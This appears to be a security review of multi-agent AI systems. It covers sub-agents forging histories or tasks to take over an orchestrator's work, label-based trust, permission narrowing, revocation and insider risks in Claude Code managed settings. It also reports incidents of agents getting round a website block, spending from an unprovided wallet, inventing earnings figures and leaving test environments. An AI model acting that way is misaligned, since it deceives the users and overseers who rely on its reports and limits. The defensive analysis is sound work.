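| Model | Bare claim | Forged history | Forged task | Deceived peers | Colluding peers | Web evidence | Tasks completed correctly |
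|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 85% | 85% | 87% | 64% | 66% | 81%; 72% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16% | 99% | 96% | 97% | 19% | 79% | 97%; 95% |
| Kimi K3 | 52% | 69% | 68% | 70% | 9% | 70% | 94%; 89% |
| GLM-5.3 | 80% | 68% | 68% | 74% | 39% | 77% | 91%; 86% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 16% | 63% | 32% | 43% | 4% | 53% | 92%; 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1% | 53% | 26% | 35% | 1% | 35% | 94%; 86% |

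The study's headline figure, an attack success rate of up to 93%, is GPT-5.6 Sol's worst result as an orchestrator. The attacker in that test must have been a different model, because GPT-5.6 Sol's highest success rate against itself is 87%. When the researchers pooled the strategies into the same two groups of three, success rates against GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 59% to 85%, depending on the attacker's model.

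Most tasks still finished correctly, so a user who checks only the results could miss the attack. At Calder Freight, the payment provider's sub-agent might report which invoices customers had paid and add that it now coordinates all billing work. If the orchestrator then sent it Ines's request to answer the complaints, the replies could be good, but the provider would have seen every complaint. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol were easier to notice than the others because its task completion rate fell from 98% without an attack to 81% or 72%.

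### Forged evidence and bare claims

Zhang and colleagues conclude that forged evidence works much better than an unsupported claim, which is true of the more sceptical models. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted an unsupported claim 16% of the time and a forged history 99% of the time. Forged evidence made almost no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, because it already accepted 83% of unsupported claims. GLM-5.3 accepted unsupported claims more often than anything else.

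The strategies also used different sub-agents as the attacker, which partly confounds the comparison. The delivery agent made the bare claims, the payment agent forged the history, and the daily planner handled the forged task, the deceived peers and the web page. An orchestrator might accept a planner coordinating others' work more readily than a food-delivery service doing so, regardless of the evidence offered.

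Every model was more likely to involve the attacker when honest sub-agents recommended doing so than when colluding sub-agents refused to cooperate. The honest sub-agents only repeated what the attacker had told them, so the orchestrator was counting one source several times. Their recommendations often led the orchestrator to give the attacker an advisory role instead of control. In tests where one model ran every agent, GPT-5.6 Sol handed over the whole task in all the successful attacks that relied on the attacker's own messages, but in only about 70% of those that involved other agents.

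In the default setup, the orchestrator's instructions didn't specify whether sub-agents could change their own roles or decide where future tasks should go. An orchestrator that accepted a false role update was gullible, but it hadn't broken a rule.

### Repetition, memory and partial defences

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. A single bare claim worked on Kimi K3 about half the time, but the chance that at least one of 12 independent attempts would work was close to 90%. For Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash, making 12 attempts instead of one raised the chance from below 20% to roughly 65%. Repeating the claim within one continuous series of tasks also made it more effective, and Gemini accepted it every time after three exposures.

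An attacker's influence can continue after its last attempt. In one run of 100 tasks with Qwen3.8 Flash, the attacker made its ninth and final attempt during task 63. Its success rate over the 15 most recent ordinary tasks had reached 20% to 30% during the attacks, then rose to about 67% near task 80. All 15 of those tasks came after the final attempt, so earlier successes don't explain the increase. The orchestrator had saved the attacker's false claims in its memory and kept acting on them. The rate later fell as ordinary tasks accumulated, but it didn't return to zero. This was a single run, so it doesn't show how often false claims persist in this way.

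The researchers tried three defences. They first told the orchestrator not to accept claims of authority from other agents, which is close to what Claude Code's header does. This cut the success rate of bare claims against GPT-5.6 Sol from 83% to 26%, and of web evidence against Gemini 3.6 Flash from 79% to 16%. But it made web evidence more effective against GPT-5.6 Sol. It also did little against a forged task, perhaps because a forged task looks like unfinished work rather than a claim of authority.

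They also stopped sub-agents from assigning work to each other. This cut the success rate of forged tasks from 85% to 52% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the attacker deceived its peers, it still took part in more than 85% of later tasks on both models tested, but only as an adviser. It could no longer hand out work, which is a useful reduction in its power. Giving the model more time to reason had no consistent benefit, and Qwen3.8 Flash became more likely to accept a forged task the longer it reasoned.

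Extra tool calls are one possible warning sign. Successful attacks added an average of 4.43 tool calls per task, compared with 0.58 for failed ones. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested whether a monitor could use this difference reliably.

No sub-agent gained a new tool in these tests, because the harness rejected any call outside the sub-agent's list. The orchestrator itself passed on the work and the information. Even when tool restrictions work perfectly, the wrong agent can therefore read the user's requests, so permissions limited to a single task and records of who delegated what also matter.

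### Labels that decide who gets the work

A sub-agent may gain authority without sending any message. Orchestrators often choose between sub-agents that run on different models, since the strongest models cost more. The harness labels each sub-agent with details such as its model's name, its tier (frontier or efficient) or whether it belongs to the same family as the orchestrator. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) tested how far these labels determine which sub-agent gets to act.

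The orchestrator in their tests couldn't change any files itself and had to work through four sub-agents. Three of these served the user. The researchers gave the fourth a private goal of ignoring the risk, carrying out an attack or seeking authority. The tasks came from 30 scenarios, such as freeing disk space with a cleaning skill that deletes every cache directory. Each scenario had 63 versions, making 1,890 tasks. The researchers ran these on 16 combinations of model and harness, which produced 27,826 valid runs.

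With truthful family labels, the orchestrator obtained the risky sub-agent's response in 25.9% of tasks. Reversing the labels, so that outsiders appeared to be relatives and vice versa, raised this to 74.6%. The reversal had a smaller effect on the system's final action, which the risky response determined in 18.1% of tasks with truthful labels and 25.3% with reversed ones.

Mao and colleagues attribute such shifts to the label alone, but their design doesn't fully support this. Seven ways of presenting labels, three private goals and three rules for how many sub-agents to consult account for all 63 versions, so the study couldn't have tested every label with every group of models. In all three examples the paper details, the models behind the sub-agents changed along with the label, so some of the near-tripling may come from the different models.

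The paper's main finding is that when another sub-agent contradicted a risky response, the orchestrator still acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases, averaged over the 16 systems, with a range of 48.0% to 100%. The paper lists only 760 runs in which the risky sub-agent's authority survived a contradiction, under 3% of the total, so a figure like Kimi K2.6's 100% may rest on few cases. According to the abstract, orchestrators acted on contradicted responses most often in the systems that did the least harm. The two Kimi models fit this pattern, but MiniMax M2.5 in OpenClaw had both the highest harm score and a rate of 90.9%.

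Asking more sub-agents offered limited protection. When the orchestrator consulted all four and one recommended something dangerous, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. The risk spread further in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator corrected its course before the first action, and in 56.5% when it did so afterwards. Corrections from a different model family also had more influence, perhaps because the orchestrator treats agreement within a family as less informative, though the study doesn't establish the reason.

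The researchers tested three defences on one model, MiniMax M3: hiding the labels, attesting them (proving that they were genuine), and making the system run a check before changing anything. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, mostly of how the orchestrator reached its decisions. The score for harm at the end of the task is less encouraging.

| Harness | No defence | Labels hidden | Labels attested | Check before acting |
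|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Hiding the labels reduced harm in only one of the three harnesses, and attesting them increased harm in all three, though only very slightly in OpenClaw. Attestation proves which model a sub-agent runs on, but not whether someone has given that model a hostile instruction or a poisoned file. A certificate that the payment provider's sub-agent runs on a Claude model would not show Ines's orchestrator what the provider had asked the sub-agent to do.

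### When there is no attacker

OpenAI has published cases of its own agents exceeding their authority without being attacked. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's disclosure page listed 19 incidents by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June. In one, a government website blocked a model's request for hospital data, and the model found a way around it. In another, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it. Both models had questioned in their written reasoning whether they should go ahead. OpenAI often took months to discover the incidents.

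Some cases more closely resemble delegation problems. OpenAI describes a model that started a second agent session with looser permissions than the job needed. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that models in separate training runs used an internal code repository as a message board. Another model couldn't find some earnings figures, so it invented them and presented them as data from the requested source. If a sub-agent did that, its orchestrator would receive a confident report with a false citation.

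Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) describes more serious cases, in which agents left restricted test environments, worked with other agents and tampered with company systems. These cases show that agents can overreach unprompted, but not how often sub-agents do so in ordinary use. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* reports that the six cases OpenAI disclosed in September came from training or evaluation.

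Teams of agents can also do harm because every member stays within its instructions. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. All the agents ran on the same Claude model and were trying to do the job well. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

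No program could meet both the safety and cost goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 at $4,000 each, or $1,080 per patient averaged over all 100. Each system therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and the teams favored saving money more than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

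More capable models don't always have larger gaps. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company can't predict how a team will behave from how a single agent behaved, or even from how the same team behaved on a different task.

The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Each programmer worked on its own module. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, notice that it was missing patients, and fix the problem once they noticed it. The researchers estimated how much this mattered by comparing the systems' safety scores before and after adjusting for those three behaviours.

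| Compared with an ordinary team | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | After adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| A team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| A team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| A team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| A team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviours account for about 84% of the single agent's advantage ((24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1). This is a statistical association, and something else that makes a run both more careful and safer could explain part of it. The language model that labelled the behaviours also knew how each run had turned out, though it had to support each label with a quotation. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

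The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a programmer whom the manager made responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. This remedy complicates defending against hostile sub-agents, because a safety lead has the same kind of broad authority that the attackers in Zhang and colleagues' study were trying to obtain. A sub-agent that announces "send everything through me so that I can check it" might be proposing a sensible fix or starting an attack. In Srinivasan and colleagues' teams, the manager appointed the lead on the researchers' instructions, rather than the lead appointing itself.

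### Is a sub-agent without hostile intent a threat actor?

A rogue sub-agent arguably counts as a threat actor, because a defender has to stop the action whatever the reason behind it. When the model met the government website's block, it looked for another way in and got around it, which security planners usually expect only of an attacker. A defence designed only for accidents would assume that an agent stops when it is blocked.

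The argument against calling the programmers on the sepsis teams threat actors is that a threat actor normally has a goal that conflicts with the user's. The programmers had no such goal and mostly did what their manager had asked. Calling them adversaries would make the term cover any badly organised project, and it would send investigators looking for a culprit when the fault lay in how someone had divided the work. Ji and colleagues gain a similar advantage by excluding agents that escalate on their own, because they can then state precisely what an attacker can do and test a defence against it.

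Analysts can classify the behaviour without settling what the agent intended. Reid and colleagues use words such as "colluding" to describe patterns of behaviour and their effects, and say explicitly that they don't mean to imply intent or moral agency. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public collection of real cases, scores each one on how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task and on what it did to avoid detection. It lists 25 incidents that involve both.

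On that basis, a sub-agent is a threat actor if it works around a refusal or hides what it did, but not if it merely neglects to check other agents' work. The distinction affects how Calder Freight should test its defences. It can test for neglect by running ordinary tasks and measuring how often something goes wrong. That average could be badly misleading for a sub-agent that looks for ways around a control, because the first gap it finds may be one that almost never causes a problem by chance.

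## Limiting the authority passed to sub-agents

Calder Freight can't always tell whether a sub-agent is hostile, hijacked or careless, but it can limit what the sub-agent is able to do. The usual rule is that a sub-agent should have no more authority than its parent had for the task, and no more than its own part of the task needs:

*Aᵢ* = *Aᵢ*₋₁ ∩ *Hᵢ* ∩ *Nᵢ*

Here *Aᵢ* is the set of actions open to agent *i*, *Aᵢ*₋₁ is its parent's set, *Hᵢ* is what the agent's own account allows, and *Nᵢ* is what its subtask needs. The intersection, ∩, contains only the actions found in every set. The chain starts with *A*₀, the actions the user allowed. Each agent adds sets to the intersection, so authority can shrink along the chain but never grow.

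Tallam's version also drops permissions that have expired. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) narrows the permitted resources, actions and kinds of data this way but combines prohibitions, so a sub-agent inherits every ban on the agents above it.

By default, coding agents don't narrow the authority they pass to sub-agents. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI in several permission modes. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write files outside the project folder exactly when its parent could.

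### The invoice example

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-step attack that the rule would stop. In the table, Ines is the user and the permissions are illustrative. Her orchestrator's account can read mail, send mail and read invoices, while the finance sub-agent's account can read and pay invoices.

| Step | Permissions without the rule | Permissions with the rule |
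|---|---|---|
| 1. Ines asks the orchestrator to summarise the invoices in her inbox | Orchestrator: read mail, send mail, read invoices | Orchestrator: read mail, read invoices |
| 2. The orchestrator opens a message from a stranger | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 3. Text in the message asks for a payment | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 4. The orchestrator passes the request to the finance sub-agent, without saying that Ines allowed only reading | Sub-agent: read invoices, pay invoices | Sub-agent: read invoices |
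| 5. The sub-agent tries to pay | The payment tool accepts its valid credentials and pays | The payment tool refuses |
| 6. The payment service identifies the caller | It sees a valid account and can't tell that the payment exceeds Ines's request | It sees that Ines's original grant didn't include payments |

The orchestrator never had permission to pay, but the finance sub-agent had its own, so limiting the authority the orchestrator passed on would not have prevented the payment. When the sub-agent tries to pay, something must compare its own permissions with what Ines granted. This check blocks the payment because she didn't allow it, even if no one recognises the message as hostile.

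### How proposals enforce the rule

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) presents a broker that gives each sub-agent a temporary credential for its subtask. The delegating agent exchanges its own credential for this narrower one, which is tied to the receiving sub-agent's identity, and the broker then checks every tool call. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when it received its parent's full credential. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds. But the 1.5 mostly reflects how small the simulated subtasks were, and the tests used no live model. An attacker who can imitate the sub-agent's identity can still use a stolen credential.

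Signed delegation records let a service check where an agent's authority came from. Surapani and colleagues describe a protocol called Human Delegation Provenance, which records the user's authorisation and has each agent add a signed entry when it delegates. A payment service could reject a request whose record doesn't lead back to a valid authorisation. The signatures prove who delegated to whom, but not that the user wanted a particular payment.

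*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) combines narrowing with a monitor outside the model. Each grant states a purpose, limits further delegation, and lists the kinds of data the agent may handle, the operations it may perform and the destinations it may send to. The monitor rejects any new grant that is broader than its parent grant, and any action outside the agent's grant. In tests with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, hostile instructions caused leaks in 38 of 45 runs without the monitor and 9 of 45 with it. The agents completed all 45 harmless tasks under the monitor, which took one or two microseconds per decision.

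Narrowing doesn't account for all of that reduction. In a companion test with scripted agents, a fixed list of approved destinations had the same 20% leak rate as DelegateGuard. But DelegateGuard stopped ten other cases that the fixed list allowed. In five, a sub-agent tried to act after someone had cancelled the task, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong data to an approved destination.

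Ji and colleagues use mandatory access control, in which agents can't change the rules that govern them. Their system, SEAgent, labels every agent, tool and database, and tracks the paths information takes between them. If a path breaks a rule, the system blocks the action or asks the user. For instance, a rule could have blocked the search agent's request to unlock the front door. SEAgent reduced attack success to 0% on the researchers' benchmarks while completing about as many tasks as an unprotected system. The researchers assumed that the tools were trustworthy.

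Muruaga tested narrowing together with other checks. The test inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results didn't depend on whether each attack could trick a model into making the call. The success rate for data theft fell from 75–100%, depending on the type of work, to 0%. The rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for attacks that deleted or destroyed something, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, such as false calendar entries.

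These checks also stopped some legitimate work. The share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve such actions. This was a much bigger drawback than the delay from checking, which was under a quarter of a millisecond in 99% of cases.

The fall in data theft came mainly from banning combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential document and then sending a message outside the company. Muruaga tested delegation separately, in 99 scripted chains of two to eight steps, and every chain gave the expected result. Those tests confirm that the software follows the rule, but they don't measure how many attacks narrowing a sub-agent's authority would stop.

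### Setting the first grant

Every later permission depends on *A*₀, which must be derived from a request in ordinary language. DelegateGuard derives it using templates, and Tran-Truong and colleagues tested what happens when the templates contain mistakes. Adding one outside web address for convenience let 30 of 45 attacks through. Leaving out permission to transmit data blocked all 45 harmless tasks.

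Every action must also go through the monitor. If the finance sub-agent can still log in to the payment service with its old password, giving it a narrower credential makes no difference. Tran-Truong and colleagues therefore recommend network restrictions that keep agents from opening their own connections.

### What current frameworks lack

Dantuluri and Sundi compared four widely used systems for building or connecting agents with eight requirements. Authority should:

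- come from a traceable human grant
- narrow at each delegation
- work only for the agent that received it
- expire quickly
- depend on keys that change automatically
- end promptly when someone revokes it
- leave a complete, tamper-evident record
- depend on checks outside the model

LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of these by default. MCP fully met one, short-lived credentials, and partly met five. For example, its credentials work only at the intended server, but it has no way to narrow authority from one agent to the next. Surapani and colleagues reached the same conclusion about MCP and found that Amazon Bedrock also lets one agent call another without narrowing permissions.

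For these ratings, Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, but only read the specification for MCP. Their two tables are inconsistent on whether MCP supports key rotation, revocation and audit records. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product that fills these gaps.

Developers can add controls where a framework has none by default. According to *Airlock* (2026), CrewAI can run a developer's check before each tool call, and AutoGen can require approval before running code. But a developer has to know that the check is needed, write it and apply it to every sub-agent.

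### Harm within the granted authority

If Ines had asked the agent to pay the invoices that were due, *A*₀ would include payments. A hostile message could then supply a false account number, and the finance sub-agent would have permission to pay that account. Tighter grants help to some extent. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a travel-booking agent that may spend up to $1,500 on a flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The limit would block a $5,000 charge but not a needlessly expensive $1,400 ticket.

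In Muruaga's tests on another benchmark, 60.4% of direct-harm attacks still succeeded because they needed only one permitted action. The ban on combinations also works only if the list of banned combinations is complete. Removing one pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%. An attacker could also read a document in one session and send it in another, since the system tracked combinations only within a session.

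Tran-Truong and colleagues prove a related limit. Suppose a sub-agent may post code-review comments that outsiders can read. A harmless comment and one containing a secret can have the same sender, purpose, data label, operation and destination. A monitor that checks only those details must treat both comments alike, so if it permits the harmless one, it also permits the leak. All nine leaks in the DelegateGuard test happened this way.

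The content filter in the tests stopped every such leak, but it let the agents complete only 20% of harmless tasks. It couldn't tell whether a secret was going to the right person.

An agent can also use its authority to obstruct another agent. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) describes two agents that handle separate incidents but share a limited slot for working on them. One agent takes the slot from the other by raising the severity of its own incident. A rule limiting each agent to its own work can't prevent this, because the agent changed only a record it is responsible for.

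### False reports and unwanted roles

Permission checks can prevent forbidden actions without improving the decisions behind them. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which one agent validated work before another carried it out. With permission checks on, the attack compromised the validator's judgement every time, but the system took no unsafe actions.

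That protection is enough to stop an attacker who wants a forbidden payment. But if the finance sub-agent falsely reports that a customer hasn't paid, Ines's agent may draft a demand for money, using only its ordinary permission to write replies. To catch this, Calder Freight would have to check the report against its payment records.

Narrowing is also weak against the Show-Up Attack, in which sub-agents talked their way into other agents' tasks without gaining new tools. DelegateGuard checks messages between agents, so it could stop an orchestrator from sending customer complaints to a payment provider's sub-agent that has no grant for them. But its delegation rule limits what a new grant contains, not who may receive it, so an orchestrator that believed the provider now handled complaints could issue a valid grant. To prevent that, Calder Freight would need a separate list of the kinds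 of work each agent may receive.

### Permissions withdrawn during a task

Ines may cancel a task while sub-agents are still working on it. Reid and colleagues say such changes must interrupt running agents, and recommend checking authority again before every privileged action. DelegateGuard does this by cancelling a grant together with every grant derived from it. A sub-agent that was waiting in a queue when Ines cancelled the task would lose its permission.

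However, the sub-agent may already have passed work to another system. Suppose it scheduled a payment with the bank for that evening. Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that stopping the sub-agent and revoking its credential might not stop the payment, because the bank has already accepted the instruction and may not check the credential again.

The solution has two parts. A central record first ends the old authority, so no agent can issue new permissions under it. Each service that could still carry out an action then starts rejecting actions that depend on that authority. In simulated tests, services accepted an already scheduled action when the controller only sent a cancellation or only updated the central record, but rejected it when both parts were in place. Calder Freight would need the bank's cooperation, and if the bank couldn't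 confirm what had happened to the payment, the system would report the outcome as unknown.

Revocation can also interrupt legitimate work. A finance sub-agent might be working for both Ines and a colleague, and shutting it down would stop the colleague's task. *VERA* (2026) proposes withdrawing a single delegation link and keeping any agent that still has authority by another valid route. Zhu and Wang add that work begun for Ines may continue under the colleague's permission only if the system confirms that this permission is sufficient for the work and records the switch.

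Asking for approval may not pause every sub-agent. Suppose one sub-agent asks Ines to approve a refund while another is ready to email the customer that the refund is on its way. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found that in all four framework designs with an approval step, a parallel action could finish before the pause took effect. The email could therefore go out before Ines had a chance to reject the refund.

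### Sub-agents that outlive their orchestrator

If an orchestrator stops without stopping its sub-agents, they can keep running unsupervised. Reid and colleagues recommend that an orchestrator pass any shutdown signal down the chain. They also suggest time limits on sub-agents, and caps on how many can run and how much computing they can use. Time limits are especially useful when an orchestrator crashes before it can send a signal, or when nobody knows that a sub-agent exists.

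Existing stop commands are unreliable. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task and removed the task from its list, but the process continued in all five runs. Codex stopped the right process, while Gemini CLI had no stop tool. These tests covered background processes, not sub-agents, but a sub-agent may start such processes. *Airlock* reports that A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, attempts cancellation without guaranteeing it, and that CrewAI offers only limits on time and repetitions.

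*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a separate shutdown controller with records that agents can't alter. The controller would use these records to find related work, cancel running and waiting tasks, turn off schedules and revoke access, then check for anything that could restart. If the records were incomplete, it might have to interrupt unrelated tasks too. It couldn't stop work that had moved to a system outside its control, such as a bank's.

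A sub-agent's power to stop other agents needs its own limits. *When Child Inherits* (2026) describes frameworks that let a sub-agent shut down another sub-agent of the same parent without a permission check. At Calder Freight, an attacker could send an email instructing the sub-agent that reads it to stop the one that checks invoices for fraud.

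## Insiders: employees, administrators and vendor staff

The limits on sub-agents are all based on what a user or company has authorised, so they offer little protection when the person giving that authority is the attacker. The number of agents an insider can influence depends on what their job allows them to write.

| Insider | What they can write | Whose agents it affects | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
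| Employee | Requests to a shared agent | The shared agent | The model's judgement; any check on the employee's own permissions |
| Developer | Project instruction files | Those of everyone who works in the repository | Code review; the company's enforced rules |
| Administrator | Managed instructions and settings | Everyone's in the company | Approval dialogs for some changes |
| Vendor staff | The system prompt, the harness or the model | Every customer's | The vendor's internal controls |

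The table ranks insiders by reach, which doesn't always match the harm they can do. For example, a clerk whose shared agent can issue refunds may cost the company more than a developer whose instruction file covers one test tool.

Some researchers use "insider" to mean an AI system rather than a person. In *Persuasion from Within* (2026), the insider is a hostile agent that takes part in a group decision with other agents. Chu uses "agentic insider threat" for a model that training has left with slightly wrong goals, with no attacker involved. Neither meaning helps much in estimating what dishonest staff can do with an agent.

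### Employees who can only ask

Suppose a company called Calder Freight runs a shared assistant in its staff chat channel. The assistant's account can read personnel files for the HR team and edit customer records for the sales team. Tom, who works in dispatch, has neither permission. He asks the assistant to plan next month's rota and to list each driver's absences with the reasons, so that the plan is fair. The assistant opens the personnel files with its own account, the file server accepts its credentials, and Tom learns which of his colleagues have been in hospital.

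Tom could change records in the same way. If he asks the assistant to correct a friend's credit limit, the customer database logs the edit as the assistant's.

Tom's request contains no hidden instructions, so a filter that checks outside content for hostile text would never examine it. Siu and colleagues describe access rights as a set *R* of pairs, each of which lets one party reach one resource. The agent has its own pairs. In Tom's case, the file server checks only the first of these two conditions:

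(assistant, personnel files) ∈ *R*

(Tom, personnel files) ∈ *R*

The first is true and the second is false. If the head of HR sent the same request, both would be true, so the wording alone can't show whether the assistant should comply.

Podala Narasimha includes the low-privilege insider in his threat model and proposes that the agent carry the requester's authority along with its own. A gateway exchanges the requester's login token for a narrower one that names both the requester and the agent. Each tool then allows only what both are permitted to do, and can log both names. He reports no measurements of how well this works.

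The rule, applied strictly, would remove one reason for having a shared assistant. Calder Freight might want dispatch staff to check whether a customer's account is on hold without opening the whole customer record. A tool that returns only "on hold" or "not on hold" would allow this, but someone would have to build one for each such question.

The rule also has to cover information the assistant already holds. Dehghantanha notes that a document search that ignores access rights can return files the user isn't entitled to see. An assistant with shared memory might save a driver's medical details while helping HR in the morning. If Tom asks about the driver that afternoon, the assistant could answer from memory without reopening the personnel file.

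### How often shared agents leak

The closest measurements concern colleagues who aren't trying to steal anything. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) contains 265 scenarios in which a team shares an agent system for tasks such as assigning work or deciding where a hospital patient should go next. Each fact has one label for whether the task needs it and another for which team members may know it. For example, a system scheduling a meeting needs to know that someone is busy from 10 to 11, but not that they have a medical appointment.

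They compared a single agent that sees everything with two arrangements that give each user a separate agent. Using separate agents greatly reduced violations, but largely because the agents shared less information of any kind. Adding memory made agents better at leaving out facts the task didn't call for, but more information reached people who weren't supposed to have it. Agents were also more likely to pass on a private fact when it looked relevant to the task. This would help Tom, since the reasons for absences look relevant to a fair rota.

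Every task had a solution that respected privacy, but even leading models did not reliably find it. Human reviewers agreed with the labels on who may see a fact only 80.6% of the time, so the labels are open to some dispute. The tests probably understate the problem because all the simulated users were cooperative, whereas a determined employee could rephrase a refused request until one version worked.

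Reid and colleagues attribute such leaks partly to training, because most language models learn to deal with one user at a time rather than to track who may know what. They cite an experiment by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which agents summarising meetings leaked private information about 40% of the time, even with explicit privacy instructions. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) found that violations increase over repeated interactions and that written policies and request filters had uneven effects. It warns against assuming that either is sufficient.

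Testing a shared agent only by asking it for forbidden things can therefore give false reassurance. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, recommend examining both what an agent does and which unauthorised actions remain possible. If Calder Freight's assistant refused a hundred requests for personnel files, it would do well on the first measure but still fail the second as long as its account could open those files for Tom.

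### Developers who edit project instructions

A developer who changes the billing project's instruction file can influence colleagues' agents. Suppose Marek, who can't access the live customer database, adds a line telling agents to refresh the project's test data from it. His own agent fails because it uses his account. When Ines's agent follows the line, it uses her account, which has access, and copies real customer records into the repository, where Marek can read them.

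This attack leaves better evidence than Tom's because the repository records who added the line and when. Podala Narasimha favours sending changes through pull requests, which let a colleague review them first and make them easy to reverse. But the reviewer has to realise that "refresh the test data" means something different on Ines's laptop than on Marek's. An enforced rule that keeps coding agents out of the live database would be more dependable, because it would work even if the reviewer missed the line.

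Developers may also be able to get around their company's rules on their own machines. Anthropic describes settings delivered from its servers as a client-side control and "not a security boundary". A user can bypass them without administrator rights on a laptop that the company doesn't manage. Claude Code doesn't fetch them if the user has set it to reach the model through another provider. Its diagnostic commands report the skipped fetch on the user's own machine.

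Settings installed through device-management software are harder to change. But Anthropic points out that they apply only to Claude Code, so they don't restrict a developer who calls the model from another program. A developer who wants to steal data they can already open also has little need to get around the agent's rules. The rules are more useful for protecting Ines's agent from Marek's line.

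### Administrators who control every agent

Calder Freight can deliver managed settings through an online console. Only the Owner and Primary Owner roles in its Claude organisation can view or edit them there. The procedure Anthropic describes for entering and saving the settings does not include approval by a second person.

Claude Code fetches the settings when it starts and checks for changes every hour, so a saved change would reach most laptops in use within about an hour. Anthropic's page on these settings says that one configuration applies to every user and separate ones for each group aren't yet supported. But its general page on managed settings says that companies on the Enterprise plan can give each group its own. If the second page is right, a company on that plan could try a change on a small group first, and an insider could target a change at one group, such as the finance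 team.

Claude Code shows a consent dialog before applying hooks and other settings that run commands, because someone could use them to run programs on every laptop from the console. If the user refuses, Claude Code exits. The dialog appears only in interactive sessions. For this purpose, Anthropic counts scripted runs, the chat panel in the VS Code editor and the Code tab of its desktop app as non-interactive.

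| Change made by an Owner | Interactive terminal session | VS Code panel, desktop Code tab or scripted run |
|---|---|---|
| New managed instructions | Applies without asking | Applies without asking |
| A hook or other command | Waits for the user's approval | Applies for that run without asking |
| A new proxy or model address | Waits for the user's approval | Applies for that run without asking |
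| A different default model | Applies without asking | Applies without asking |
| Usage reporting switched off | Applies without asking | Applies without asking |

An employee who uses only the VS Code panel might never see the dialog. The last row also matters to investigators, because switching off usage reporting stops the flow of data to the company's own analytics dashboard.

Earlier versions of Claude Code asked users to approve managed instructions too. Version 2.1.260 removed this step, on the grounds that the text is guidance for the model and permission checks still apply to the model's actions. This reasoning makes sense for malware but is less reassuring if an Owner is dishonest, because the agent may already have permission to carry out the Owner's new instruction. Restoring the approval dialog might not help much, though, since few employees would feel able to refuse their employer's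 instructions.

### When settings conflict or fail to arrive

An Owner may also be able to override rules set by someone else. A company can deliver managed settings through both the console and device-management software. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains at least one ordinary setting and ignores most of the others, and the console ranks above device management. If Calder Freight's security team delivers all its rules through device management and leaves the console empty, an Owner who adds a single instruction in the console would switch off most of those rules. Claude Code shows no warning, although its status command lists the sources it skipped.

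Claude Code still reads a few restrictions from every source, including a lock that limits network access to approved domains. While that lock is on, Claude Code combines the approved lists from all sources, so an Owner can add a domain from the console, normally without triggering the approval dialog. An Owner could therefore tell agents to send reports to a new address and open the network to it without any user's agreement.

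Administrators can set Claude Code to combine all the sources, with the strictest value applying to locks. But Claude Code reads that setting from the highest-ranked source in use, so an Owner acting alone through the console can leave it out.

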